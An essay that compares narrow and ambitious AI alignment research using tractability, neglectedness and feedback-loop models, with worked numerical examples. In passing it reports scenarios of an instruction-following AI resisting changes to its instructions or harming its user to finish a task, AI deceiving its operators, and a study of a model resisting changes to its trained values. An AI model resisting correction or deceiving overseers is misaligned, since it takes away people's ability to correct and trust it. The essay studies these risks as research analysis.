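# Tractability and feedback loops as reasons to favor narrow over ambitious alignment research

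## Narrow and ambitious alignment research, and the argument over which comes first

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people have for them. Researchers disagree about which aims to work on. Some try to get a system to do what its user asks for and means, such as fixing a bug or summarizing a report without inventing anything. Others ask what a system should value in the long run, when it may be more capable than the people it serves and may face decisions nobody has made before.

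Narrow alignment research concerns how to make an AI system do what its users or operators ask and mean, on tasks those people can largely judge. Ambitious alignment research concerns what an AI system should value or aim at in the long run, including in cases people have never judged. Many researchers think the narrow work should come first because they can test it and watch it improve. Critics reply that ease of testing is a poor guide to importance and draws effort toward easy problems.

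### Two readings of "learning what I want"

The two labels follow *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He imagines an AI system built to learn what its user wants and help the user get it, a goal he notes people interpret in very different ways. On the ambitious interpretation, the system learns the user's preferences over very long-term outcomes. It could keep pursuing those outcomes after the user died, and if humanity disappeared tomorrow, it could rebuild the kind of civilization people would have wanted. From month to month, it might do things the user would never have chosen, because it judged that they better served the user's deeper aims.

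On the narrow reading, the system learns the subgoals the user is pursuing now, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday, preferably without inconveniencing anyone. It may correct the user's mistakes, but only those the user would recognize as mistakes. Christiano treats the two readings as ends of a spectrum. His impression is that people who come to the subject through AI safety mostly have the ambitious reading in mind, while more practical researchers have the narrow one.

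Christiano thinks ambitious alignment is hard for reasons that more computing power would not remove. People give inconsistent answers even to simple questions, such as how to weigh their own welfare against that of others, and he doubts that there is always a single fact about "what I want" for a system to find. An ambitious system would also have to extend those answers to less familiar questions, such as which kinds of creatures matter or how many people there should be.

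Rohin Shah, in *What is narrow value learning?* (2019), draws the line slightly differently. Shah defines narrow value learning as anything that produces the behavior people want in some limited domain, with no expectation that it will carry over to novel circumstances. The simplest version is imitation, where the system copies a supervisor and so can do no better than that supervisor. A system can also learn from a supervisor's preferences between behaviors, which can take it past human performance because people can often recognize a good result they could not have produced. Shah then ranks systems by how broad their domain is, from near the bottom, where a system works out what food a person likes, to near the top, where it works out the person's life goals and helps achieve them. When the domain is every possible situation, narrow value learning becomes ambitious value learning plus some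 way of getting the system to act on what it has learned.

A reader pointed out to Shah that the two definitions classify some cases differently. Plain copying of human actions is narrow under Shah's definition, which is based only on behavior, but arguably not under Christiano's, which is based on what the system has learned. Shah answered that he had reused the term on purpose, since both definitions seemed to him to describe the same thing, and a good enough copier would have to learn the person's subgoals anyway. The disagreement matters little for which research should come first, because under either definition narrow work is limited to cases where a person can look at what the system did and judge whether it was right.

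### Four targets for one request

Researchers have proposed several aims for AI systems, and the differences are easier to see if we apply each aim to the same request. Suppose a user tells an AI assistant, "Book me a dentist's appointment for Tuesday."

*Instruction following* means doing what a given instruction asks. An assistant that merely follows instructions, when asked to book a free slot on Tuesday, will book the only one available even if the user will be on a plane then. Programmers faced this gap between literal instructions and what people intend long before modern AI. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes an old Symbolics computer with a command called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean", which tried to guess what the programmer had intended after an error and succeeded surprisingly often.

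*Intent alignment* means trying to do what the person giving an instruction wants, beyond the instruction's literal words. The assistant sees the flight in the calendar and asks whether Wednesday would do. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Christiano calls an AI aligned with an operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He counts an assistant as aligned even if it buys apples because it believes the operator likes them, when the operator in fact prefers oranges, since its motive was right and only its information was wrong. His definition excludes the problem of working out which thing is right, partly because he thinks that problem is less urgent and likely to need different techniques. He concedes that the definition is extremely imprecise, and that nobody can build such a system without a clearer idea of what "what H wants" means.

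*Value specification* means stating the values an AI system should act on, or defining a way for it to learn them. In the dentist example, this involves questions the user never raised, such as whether the assistant should take the last slot if another patient is in pain, how much the user's health should count against the user's dislike of dentists, and what the assistant should do on a day when nobody has asked it for anything. A specification has to answer such questions in advance or provide a procedure for answering them. According to Shah, this is especially difficult in novel situations, because people have not yet fully developed the criteria for judging the outcome that a system would need to learn.

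*Extrapolated volition* is what people would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more the people they wish to be. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his example, Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a plain sense Fred wants box B. Likewise, the dentist's patient may have a toothache that comes from the sinuses, and would want a different doctor if they knew. Yudkowsky calls this a short-distance extrapolation, because the person would agree as soon as someone explained it. At medium distance, the person would agree only after long education and argument, and at long distance, their present self would find the conclusion incomprehensible. Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on humankind's extrapolated wishes where those wishes agree.

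Narrow research aims at instruction following and intent alignment, while ambitious research aims at value specification and extrapolated volition. The border is not sharp. A user who asks an assistant to look after the family's interests for the next century has given an instruction that nobody can carry out well without taking a view on values. Yudkowsky's distances roughly show where narrow work stops. He thought that a person helping a friend should not extrapolate the friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, and most researchers who pursue intent alignment keep to about the same limit.

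### The priority argument

The case for putting narrow research first has four premises:

1. Narrow research has tests that track its progress.
2. Research with such tests advances further for the same effort.
3. Ambitious research has no such tests and advances little.
4. Effort should go where it buys the most progress, weighted by what is at stake.

Therefore narrow research deserves priority.

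Researchers have defended different parts of this argument, but few have defended all of it. Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) is an early statement of the part about feedback. Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted researchers to take existing models that might know more than many people about some subject, such as health, and find out how to get the best advice from them. She expected funders and peers to find it easier to tell whether a paper in this area was progress, and she thought one experienced researcher could direct a number of others in "tractable day-to-day work with reasonably good feedback loops". She described conceptual research, which people judge mainly by thinking and arguing, as often foggy and extremely hard to advance without a particular kind of inspiration or taste.

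Cotra's observations support premises 1 and 3 only if narrow targets are also the ones that lend themselves to experiment. She compared two methods, experiments on large models and pen-and-paper thinking, whereas the priority argument compares targets. In principle, someone could run experiments on values, or theorize about intent without using a model. She also broadly favored the conceptual work and wanted to add to it.

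One argument for premise 2 comes from the history of deep learning, the method behind current AI. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that basically all progress in deep learning had come from experiment, often through crude hacks and intuitions, and very little from sophisticated theory. He expected alignment to go the same way. This is a reasonable starting guess, but it assumes that making a system safe resembles making it capable. Someone improving a system's abilities can usually tell soon whether a change worked, and the two sides disagree partly about whether the same is true of safety.

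Premise 1 is plausible partly because narrow research is defined as work on tasks whose results people can largely judge. It is an open question whether we can learn much from good results on those tasks about the cases that worry alignment researchers, where the system is more capable, the stakes are higher and no one can check the results.

Tractability, roughly how far a given increase in effort goes toward solving a problem, is only one of the factors multiplied together in Premise 4. Suppose a year of work would solve a tenth of the narrow problem or a hundredth of the ambitious one. Narrow research still comes second if more than ten times as much depends on the ambitious problem. So a defender of the argument needs some reason to think that a good share of what is at stake depends on the narrow problem.

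### Herd's case for instruction following

In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), Seth Herd argues that developers should give artificial general intelligence (AGI) the single central goal of doing what its human principals tell it to do. He uses AGI to mean a system that has its own goals, reflects on itself and keeps learning. Giving it this goal avoids the hard problem of specifying human values precisely and stably enough to hand a machine control of the future. Herd says that people do not know what they want from the far future, and that they could work it out as they go with an AI that takes instructions.

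Herd compares the system he wants to a good employee who, when asked for a report, first confirms which report is wanted, from which sources and by when. Even if this employee is quite certain that the boss, deep down, wants a vacation, they won't arrange one without asking. Herd's target is therefore broader than bare instruction following, because the system has to understand what people mean by their instructions and check before doing anything consequential. But it should not act on wants that people haven't expressed.

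The employee comparison is also why Herd expects errors to be survivable. Operators can tell such a system to be honest about its goals, ask how it would interpret various commands, and shut it down and rebuild it when they dislike the answers. A system that is roughly right can then help its operators correct it further. This feedback loop runs between the operators and the machine, whereas the loop in premise 1 runs between researchers and their experiments. Herd's argument therefore reaches a similar conclusion to the priority argument for a different reason, and it could hold even if the tests that researchers now use turned out to be poor.

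Herd assumes that AI will take months or years to go from near-human to superhuman ability, and says his instruction-following scheme would be much less workable if the change came fast. The system must also already be trying, at least partly, to follow instructions, because its answers to its operators' questions are worth little if it is deceiving them. Taken to an extreme, the goal of following instructions could lead a system to kill its user after the first instruction so that nothing interrupted the task. Herd claims that aiming at instructions is a better idea than aiming at values. He does not claim that building such a machine is wise, and thinks a complete pause would probably be wiser.

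A year later, Herd was less sure that instruction-following would be easy to achieve and more sure that developers would try it. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), he observes that a system trained to complete its latest instruction has a reason to resist anyone who would change that instruction, which weakens the hope that it will stop on command. He also worries about users who trick a model into obeying them, about many people each commanding a powerful AI, and about the unpredictable result of training a system both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. He still thinks instruction-following is probably an easier target than values, and he now hopes for an instruction-following AI good enough to help people solve the problem of values.

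Others defend the narrow target because it leaves more room for error. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith contrasts an AI that safely follows instructions with a "sovereign" AI, whose values are good enough that people could let it shape the future without ever correcting it. He grants that slightly wrong values might be ruinous in a sovereign. But an instruction-following AI only has to reject dangerous options in the situations it meets, and he thinks it could do that even with strange or somewhat flawed motives. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak defines solving the technical problem narrowly, as getting an AI to follow the words and intent of its instructions and report honestly on what it does, whether or not it loves humanity.

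### Objections, and the premises they attack

The best-known objection to the priority argument is that it equates visible progress with useful progress. Measurability bias is the tendency to put more effort into problems where progress is easy to see than their importance warrants. John Wentworth, in *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem, and What To Do About It* (2024), argues that this bias has already shaped the field. Researchers who choose easy problems have results to show after a few months, so they continue and keep getting funded, while those who choose hard problems can't find a way to make progress and leave. He compares this to the streetlight effect, searching for lost keys where the light is instead of where they fell. Wentworth can accept premise 2, since work with tests may well move faster. He denies premise 1 in the sense the argument needs, because he thinks the tests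 track progress on something other than the problem that matters. His complaint about funding is in effect that people apply premise 4 without weighting by stakes. One reviewer of the essay replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is simply correct prioritization by tractability. Wentworth's objection depends on the claim that most current work misses the hard problems, which he chose not to argue in the essay, referring readers to others instead. Without that claim, his account shows how a field could go astray but doesn't establish that alignment research has done so.

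Ambitious questions can attract too much effort because anyone can hold an opinion on them, much as narrow ones can because their scores are easy to read. In 2004 Yudkowsky opened his account of extrapolated volition by warning that arguing about what an AI should want is "easy, fun, and distracting", and that attention goes to whatever is easiest to argue about. He thought the technical task of getting an AI to have any chosen goal without disaster was harder and more pressing.

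Barak, who favors the narrow target, gives a different reason to doubt premise 1. He worries less about total failure than about partial success, where an AI passes enough tests for a company to deploy it and people discover the damaging exceptions too late. His comparison with computer security supports both sides. Engineers have made each generation of iPhone harder to break into by repeated improvement, as a believer in feedback would predict, but it is still hard even to specify what it means for a system to be secure.

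Some researchers dispute premise 3, arguing that work on values has had visible results. In an essay on obedience and alignment (2025), Beren Millidge discusses a study in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus resisted attempts to change the values its developers had trained into it. Many people took this as a warning, but Millidge considers it an impressive success because the values were deeply instilled and the model reasoned from them well. If he is right, developers can observe whether they have instilled a set of values, but they would still need a way to find out whether it was the right set. Premise 3 is most plausible about that second task. Wentworth disputes the premise for a different reason, saying that people with the training of a postdoctoral physicist do see ways to make progress on the hard problems, so slow progress may reflect who has been working on them.

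Premise 4 draws objections even from people who accept the other three. Christiano calls the narrow approach "relatively tractable" but doubts that anything short of the most ambitious version solves the problem people ultimately care about. He argues that a clever enough machine will make far better long-term plans than humans can, and that people will want to use those plans, which requires much more than correcting errors they can recognize. He then describes three ways the narrow approach might still work. A system might learn robust intermediate goals, such as keeping its user in effective control, and use its full abilities to pursue them. It might help people deliberate with fewer errors until they could say what they value. Or people might manage sophisticated plans by working with assistants that serve their short-term goals. Christiano expects that good narrow value learning would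 make the ambitious problem significantly simpler, though he admits that nobody understands the relationship between the two very well. How much weight premise 4 gives to narrow progress depends largely on that relationship.

Narrow progress could also do harm. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that solving intent alignment before finding a way to align AI with the values of society would not lower the risk of catastrophe enough, and may raise it. Barak sees a related danger in obedience. He notes that governments would be unlikely to deploy an AI that might leak evidence of illegal spying or refuse an order to launch a nuclear weapon, yet human employees who did such things have protected the public in the past. Richard Ngo, who once worked at OpenAI, concludes in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026) that the practical, experimental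 turn in alignment research did a great deal to make AI systems more powerful. His main example is the work on training language models from human feedback, which contributed to ChatGPT. Ngo does not claim to know that faster progress in AI has been bad for the world. But if he is right about the history, an assessment of narrow research should consider how it has sped up AI development as well as what it has achieved.

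Some researchers accept most of the premises but resist the conclusion. One commenter on Herd's essay was more skeptical than Herd about AI that follows instructions and less skeptical about AI with good values. The commenter was very uncertain about both, and thought it worth doing technical research toward the two in parallel.

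## What it means for a research problem to be tractable

To apply premise 4, we need to compare what one more researcher would achieve on narrow problems with what the same person would achieve on ambitious ones. Donors and career advisers make the same kind of comparison when they ask, for instance, whether to fight malaria or try to prevent nuclear war. They call this cause prioritization, and many of them use a formula that breaks the comparison into three factors.

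### The formula

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets the formula out for people choosing careers. The good that one more person does is the product of:

- importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in effort
- neglectedness = proportional increase in effort ÷ extra person

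When we multiply these, "share of the problem solved" cancels between the first two lines and "proportional increase in effort" cancels between the last two, leaving good done per extra person (or dollar).

The formula has no empirical content, because its units cancel whatever the facts are. In a talk, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2016), then at Oxford University, called the factorization mathematically trivial but defended it, saying that people find the parts easier to interpret and measure than the whole. He described tractability as an elasticity, a ratio between two proportional changes. If S is the share of the problem solved and x the effort so far, tractability is dS ÷ (dx/x), and neglectedness is 1/x.

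Tractability in this sense is the progress that a given percentage increase in effort would bring, so it leaves out how many people already work on the problem. One new researcher is a 5% increase in a field of 20 but a 0.1% increase in a field of 1,000. Calling a problem tractable because a single newcomer could make noticeable progress on it confuses tractability with neglectedness. To separate the two, 80,000 Hours asks what share of the remaining problem a doubling of effort would solve. When it introduced this measure, it suggested 10% to 100% for a problem where progress is easy and about 1% where progress is slow. These are expected values, so a 10% chance of solving the whole problem counts the same as being certain to solve 10% of it.

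### Solvable, responsive and visible

In ordinary speech, "tractable" can mean that people are able to solve a problem, that more effort produces more progress, or that people can tell whether they are making progress. Any of these can be true without the others.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was solvable all along. But mathematicians tried and failed to prove it for more than 160 years, as Yates (2026) recounts in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. In that time, nobody could say how near a proof was. Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved it in November 2026. The proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians had confirmed every step with several checking programs by the next day, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic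 mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

Effort can lower the risk of accidental nuclear war, through better warning systems and more careful procedures, but no amount of effort will bring the risk to zero. And when a year passes without a war, nobody can tell from that whether the precautions prevented one.

A problem can have excellent feedback and still be intractable. Someone trying to build a perpetual motion machine can use a meter to check immediately whether it puts out more energy than it takes in, but it never will, no matter how many inventors work on it.

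A problem can also become less responsive to effort while progress on it stays easy to see. Drug approvals are easy to count, but Scannell, writing for the OECD, reports that the number of new drugs US regulators approved per billion inflation-adjusted research dollars fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, before a modest recovery.

Premise 1 of the priority argument is about visibility, and premise 2 is about responsiveness. Premise 3 links the two, but a lack of tests is only weak evidence that ambitious research makes little progress. The formula behind premise 4 includes only responsiveness, so visibility matters there indirectly, to the extent that feedback helps researchers waste less effort.

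### Why returns might be logarithmic

Predicting progress as a field grows takes an assumption about returns to effort as well as an estimate of tractability today. The usual assumption is that returns are logarithmic, meaning each doubling of effort solves about the same share of the problem. Going from 20 researchers to 40 then achieves as much as going from 40 to 80. If each doubling solves another g percentage points of the problem and n people already work on it, one more person adds g × log₂((n+1)/n) percentage points, or roughly 1.44 × g/n when n is large.

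Cotton-Barratt derived this pattern in 2014 from our ignorance of how hard a problem is. He had in mind one-off problems such as building an economical fusion reactor, proving or disproving Goldbach's conjecture, or writing down a concrete description of human values, which is close to value specification. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but we could estimate the cost fairly well, whereas we don't know the cost of solving the other problems even to within a factor of ten.

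His model gives each problem a difficulty D. Effort short of D achieves nothing, and effort of D solves the problem completely. Nobody knows D, so we spread our probability evenly over orders of magnitude between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y. The chance that a total effort z is enough is then

ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a problem might take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, and that each of the four tenfold ranges in between is equally likely to contain the true figure. Each tenfold increase in effort then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds about 7.5. The chance rises gradually because we don't know how much effort the problem needs, even though the problem itself is solved all at once or not at all.

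If we spend z without success, we cross out the part of the range below z and rescale the rest. The chance of success from one more unit of effort becomes 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/z)). After 1,000 fruitless researcher-years in the example, the next doubling has about a 15% chance of success, twice the earlier figure. This odd increase comes from assuming that a solution certainly exists below the ceiling y. Someone who suspects that the problem has no solution should grow more suspicious with every failure, which pushes down their estimate of the chance of success.

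In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt split tractability further into the chance that the problem is ever solved, a factor for how far off the solution may be on a logarithmic scale, and a factor for whether success is within range yet. A perpetual motion machine fails on the first, while sending people to other stars fails on the last because it is possible but certainly won't happen soon. When a problem may well be soluble and might turn out to be easy, only the logarithmic factor remains, and he thought it could rarely change the answer by more than about tenfold. He concluded that tractability may matter less than importance or neglectedness.

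Whole research fields can show logarithmic returns for a different reason. Cotton-Barratt considered a field with many separate problems whose difficulties range over several orders of magnitude. Researchers solve the easy ones early, and each later success takes more effort. One of his simulations had 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, and researchers worked on all of them at once because they couldn't tell which were easy. After 1,000 units of effort, the return on an extra unit was about a quarter of what it had been after 200. With logarithmic returns, it would have been a fifth. The pattern holds only if no single discovery is worth far more than the rest, and it can break down near the beginning or end of a field.

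Narrow alignment research fits this second account fairly well, since a good number of people work on its many partly separate problems. Ambitious research fits it badly, because it is near its beginning and much of its value may depend on one or two discoveries, such as a sound way of specifying values. A logarithmic curve for ambitious research would have to come from our ignorance of its difficulty, so the curve is less reliable as a forecast.

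### Do most problems fall within a hundredfold range?

According to a popular rule of thumb, the tractability of most problems falls within a hundredfold range. The baseline is a problem for which doubling the effort is expected to solve 10%. A problem ten times less tractable would gain 1% per doubling, so it would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the effort, to gain the same 10%. Most solvable problems would progress further than that with a thousand times the resources. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be solved after one doubling, and important problems that easy seldom stay unsolved.

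The rule's defenders used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a very hard problem that a thousandfold increase in effort would probably solve. Its proof confirms that it was solvable but provides less evidence about the rule, because the breakthrough came with a new kind of resource, and nobody knows how many doublings of ordinary mathematical effort it was worth.

The rule also has acknowledged exceptions for problems that are impossible in theory, problems whose returns are far from logarithmic, and problems that nobody has a plan for attacking. 80,000 Hours allows for more variation, with a scoring table that runs from 0.01% to 100% of a problem per doubling, a ten-thousandfold range. It also considers tractability typically the hardest factor to score, because it requires a forecast, while the other factors mostly require measurement.

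The most detailed criticism is in Lizka's *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a guide to errors in back-of-the-envelope estimates that use the three factors. Lizka thinks the argument for the rule is sound for problems, but people often apply the rule to approaches, and there may be a limit to how much an approach can achieve. For example, Lizka thinks no amount of spending on technical alignment research could reduce the risk of rogue AI making the Earth uninhabitable to about zero.

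The rule is easier to misuse on broad problems than on narrow ones. Lizka imagines a project to vaccinate 100 people, which someone then redefines to include 100,000 others who are extremely difficult to reach, perhaps because they are in a war zone. Importance goes up a thousandfold, neglectedness hardly changes, and a person who trusts the rule will cut tractability by a hundredfold at most. The project now looks ten times better, although the money would still go to the same 100 people. The same mistake is easy to make with ambitious alignment. If we define it as making the whole long-run future go as people would want on reflection, its importance is enormous, and someone applying the rule would assign it a respectable tractability that nobody has shown it to have. A fairer estimate would count only the part of that goal that present-day researchers could affect.

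### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that narrow and ambitious alignment have equal stakes. Narrow alignment has 1,000 researchers, and each doubling of their number adds 10 percentage points to the chance of solving it in time. Ambitious alignment has 20 researchers, and each doubling adds 1 percentage point.

| | Narrow | Ambitious |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers now | 1,000 | 20 |
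| Gain per doubling | 10 points | 1 point |
| Increase in effort from one more person | 0.1% | 5% |
| Gain from one more person | 0.014 points | 0.070 points |

The last row uses the logarithmic formula, which gives 10 × log₂(1,001/1,000) for narrow work and 1 × log₂(21/20) for ambitious work. The ambitious problem is ten times less tractable, but a new researcher there adds about five times as much because the field is fifty times smaller. A new researcher would add more in narrow work only if the ambitious gain per doubling fell below about 0.2 points, or if about five times as much were at stake in the narrow problem.

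Growing a field a hundredfold takes about 6.6 doublings. If each doubling adds 1 percentage point to the chance of success, going from 20 ambitious researchers to 2,000 would raise that chance by between 6 and 7 points. If each doubling adds 0.2 points, the increase would be about 1.3 points. With these figures, a person who would send the next researcher to narrow work has to be very pessimistic about the ambitious problem. They also have to reject the hundredfold rule for this case, because narrow work sits exactly at the rule's baseline, and ambitious work is still the better choice at the rule's floor of 1 point per doubling. The priority argument then depends on ambitious alignment being an exception to the rule, most plausibly because nobody has a plan for attacking it.

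This result is still fragile, because nearly all of the advantage of ambitious research comes from counting only 20 people as working on it, and that count depends on whom we include. Lizka warns against measuring importance by a broad mission and neglectedness by the few people who use its name. If 80 moral philosophers, economists and others are doing equally relevant work under different labels, the total is 100 and the advantage disappears. We could leave them out, as 80,000 Hours usually does with indirect effort, but then we should expect a smaller gain from doubling the 20, because the people we left out may already have tried the promising ideas.

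A field may also be small because its problem is hard. 80,000 Hours observes that few people try to prevent the underlying causes of ageing partly because many scientists believe the problem is very hard. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that neglect tells us less about the value of extra effort when the people already allocating resources share our values. Most alignment researchers want roughly the same outcome, so if 1,000 of them have considered a narrow problem and an ambitious one, and only 20 chose the ambitious one, their choices are some evidence that progress on it is hard. That evidence is weaker if they chose the narrow problem partly because narrow work is easier to publish and fund.

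80,000 Hours, which uses the formula, reports reasonable confidence in a ranking only when one problem scores about a hundred times better than another. By that standard, a fivefold advantage is too small to be confident in the ranking.

"Priority" can mean how many people a problem should have in total or where the next person should go. Cotton-Barratt called these absolute and marginal priority in his 2016 talk. Under logarithmic returns and equal stakes, the ideal shares are proportional to the gains per doubling, so with the figures above, the best division of all 1,020 researchers would put about 927 on narrow work and 93 on ambitious work. Narrow work should therefore have ten times as many people in total, but the next person should still go to ambitious work.

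### If nothing happens below a threshold

Suppose ambitious research achieves nothing until 200 people work on it, perhaps because it needs specialists in several disciplines who can check one another's ideas. Adding only a 21st researcher then achieves nothing, so premise 4 favors narrow work at the margin.

A funder who could hire 180 people at once would gain about 2.4 points by adding them all to narrow work, which would then have 1,180 researchers. Adding them to ambitious research instead would bring it to 200 people and gain 3.3 points, if it catches up with its original curve at that size. The larger investment would then be worth making, even though every small step toward it looks worthless. But if the funder stops at 150, there is no gain.

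When nobody knows where the threshold is, Cotton-Barratt's model applies again. Each new researcher has a small chance of being the one who gets the field over the threshold, so expected returns grow gradually as researchers join. This holds only if the threshold might be close. If we are confident that reaching it takes thousands of people, or knowledge that nobody has yet, then ambitious alignment is like interstellar travel. It may be solvable and well worth solving, but a little more effort now does almost nothing directly to solve it.

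### Low progress and unknown progress

People who call ambitious research intractable may mean that it makes little progress or that they can't tell how much progress it makes. These two meanings lead to different conclusions under premise 4.

If we know that progress is low, we put a small number into the formula. With the invented figures, if the gain is 0.05 points per doubling, the formula favors narrow work for the next researcher unless at least four times as much depends on the ambitious problem.

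If we don't know the gain, we have to average over the possibilities, and the average can be much higher than the most likely value. Suppose doubling ambitious effort has a 90% chance of gaining nothing and a 10% chance of gaining 5 points. The average gain is 0.5 points, and the next researcher does more than twice as much good there, on average, as on narrow work, although the effort will probably achieve nothing. So being unable to measure progress on ambitious work is no reason to assume the gain is zero.

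But this reasoning can support nearly any conclusion. If we change the 10% to 3%, the average falls to 0.15 and the estimate favors narrow work. Nobody has evidence about values research that would show which probability is more accurate. Lizka calls the result of such estimates "conclusion-laundering", because a guess based on the author's opinion ends up looking like a calculation.

The averages can also mislead if tractability and importance are linked. For example, questions about values might be either fairly easy but minor, because people will stay in control and can correct mistakes, or extremely hard and decisive, because they won't. In this example, each case has a 50% chance. A doubling gains 5 points in the easy case, where the stakes are 0.2, and 0.01 points in the hard case, where the stakes are 10. Multiplying the average gain by the average stakes gives about 12.8, while multiplying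 gain by stakes within each case and then averaging gives 0.55. The first method overstates the value of the work more than twentyfold because it mostly multiplies the easy case's gain by the hard case's stakes.

Uncertainty can be a reason to fund a little ambitious research as an experiment. 80,000 Hours notes that trying a neglected problem has extra value because it may turn out to be more solvable than people thought. If five researchers spent two years on a question about values and learned whether their approach was working, that knowledge could guide many later decisions. If they were still as unsure as when they started, the work might still have helped, but it wouldn't improve the estimate in premise 4.

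## What feedback gives a researcher, and when it misleads

According to premise 2 of the priority argument, research with tests advances further for the same effort. The obvious reason is that researchers can stop working on ideas once they learn those ideas have failed. The benefit depends on the quality of the tests, and researchers whose tests measure the wrong thing can move quickly in a useless direction.

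### How a loop turns guesses into progress

Suppose a team wants a language model to stop inventing facts when it summarizes documents. The team tries each of ten training changes on a small version of the model and counts the invented facts in 500 summaries. Seven changes make no difference, one makes the problem worse and two help. The team combines the two that help and reads the remaining errors. Most involve dates, which suggests what to try next.

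The team can use the error count to choose among the ideas it already has, and examining the errors prompts new ideas. Nobody needs to understand in advance why the model invents facts, because a bad guess wastes only a few days. After twenty rounds, the team may have a method that none of its members could have designed at the start.

How useful feedback is to a researcher depends on five properties of the loop. Speed is the time between trying an idea and seeing the result. Resource use is how much money, computing power or expert attention each trial takes. Noise is how much the result would vary if the team repeated the trial. Validity is how closely the score tracks what the team cares about. Coverage is how fully the tests include the cases that matter.

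Researchers can reduce noise by repeating a trial. If random error in one trial varies as much as the real differences between ideas do, the scores correlate with the ideas' true quality at 0.71, and averaging four trials raises that to 0.89. But repetition can't fix poor validity, because a grader that overlooks invented quotations will overlook them in every trial.

Peer review gives researchers slow and noisy feedback. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment that the AI conference NeurIPS ran in 2014 and again in 2021, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

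Automatic tests of software are fast and cheap, but less valid than they look. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects in its *Research Update* (2025). AI agents often wrote code that worked but was hard to use as it stood, because it lacked tests or was badly written. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a similar result for a popular benchmark, where the software's maintainers would have rejected many solutions that passed the automatic grader.

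A feedback loop also gradually trains researchers to guess which ideas will work. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein considered when such intuitions deserve trust. Kahneman had documented errors of judgment, and Klein had studied experts, such as fire commanders, who make good decisions quickly, but they agreed on what reliable intuition requires. The environment must contain stable relationships between observable cues and later outcomes, and the person must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Chess masters and experienced firefighters meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or forecast politics years ahead generally don't, however long they have been doing it. Their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

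Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and he infected the patients because he didn't wash his hands. Regular, clear feedback made him more confident in a skill he didn't have.

By these standards, a researcher who has worked on value specification for ten years without seeing a proposal succeed or fail has little reason to trust their sense of which proposals are promising. A researcher who gets a benchmark score every day is in a better position, but may be learning to raise the score without learning what makes a system safe.

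### A few good tests or many weak ones

A simple model shows how validity trades off against the number of ideas tested. Give each idea a true value and a test score, both normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let r be the correlation between them. An idea with score s then has an expected true value of r × s. If we test n ideas and pick the one with the highest score, its expected true value is

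r × m(n),

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. That maximum is about 1.54 for ten draws, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.

| Ideas tested | Expected value at r = 0.8 | Expected value at r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.23 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.01 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.59 | 0.97 |

Testing ten ideas well is better than testing a thousand badly. At r = 0.3, we would need to test nearly 30,000 ideas to match the ten good tests. The expected maximum grows very slowly with the number of ideas, so going from ten to a thousand only about doubles the gain, as doubling r would.

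The weak test also makes progress look better than it is. The top-scoring of the thousand ideas scores 3.24 on average but is worth only 0.97. A funder who compares scores will prefer it to the top-scoring of the ten well-tested ideas, which scores 1.54 and is worth 1.23.

Fast, weak tests do better when researchers can build on each winner. Suppose a team runs three rounds of ten ideas at r = 0.3, and each round starts from the previous winner with the same spread of possible improvements. The total gain is about 1.38, more than the 1.23 from a single round with the good test. If the weak test takes a day and the good one a year, the weak test gives much faster progress. This may be the best argument for premise 2, and it fits Aschenbrenner's picture of deep learning as a long series of crude experiments.

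But the argument assumes that r stays at 0.3. As a team keeps selecting on the same score, it tends to use up the changes that improve both the score and what it is meant to measure, leaving those that exploit flaws in the test. Once r reaches zero, further rounds raise only the score. If r becomes negative, testing more ideas does more harm. At r = −0.2, the best-scoring of ten ideas has an expected value of −0.31, and the best-scoring of a thousand has −0.65.

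Poor coverage lowers r too. Suppose half of the variation in an idea's value comes from how it performs on cases like the tested ones, where r is 0.8, and the other half comes from unrelated cases that nobody can test yet. The overall correlation drops to 0.57, and the gain from ten ideas drops from 1.23 to 0.87. Narrow alignment research may be in this position, with good tests for present tasks but an unknown correlation between test results and what happens later.

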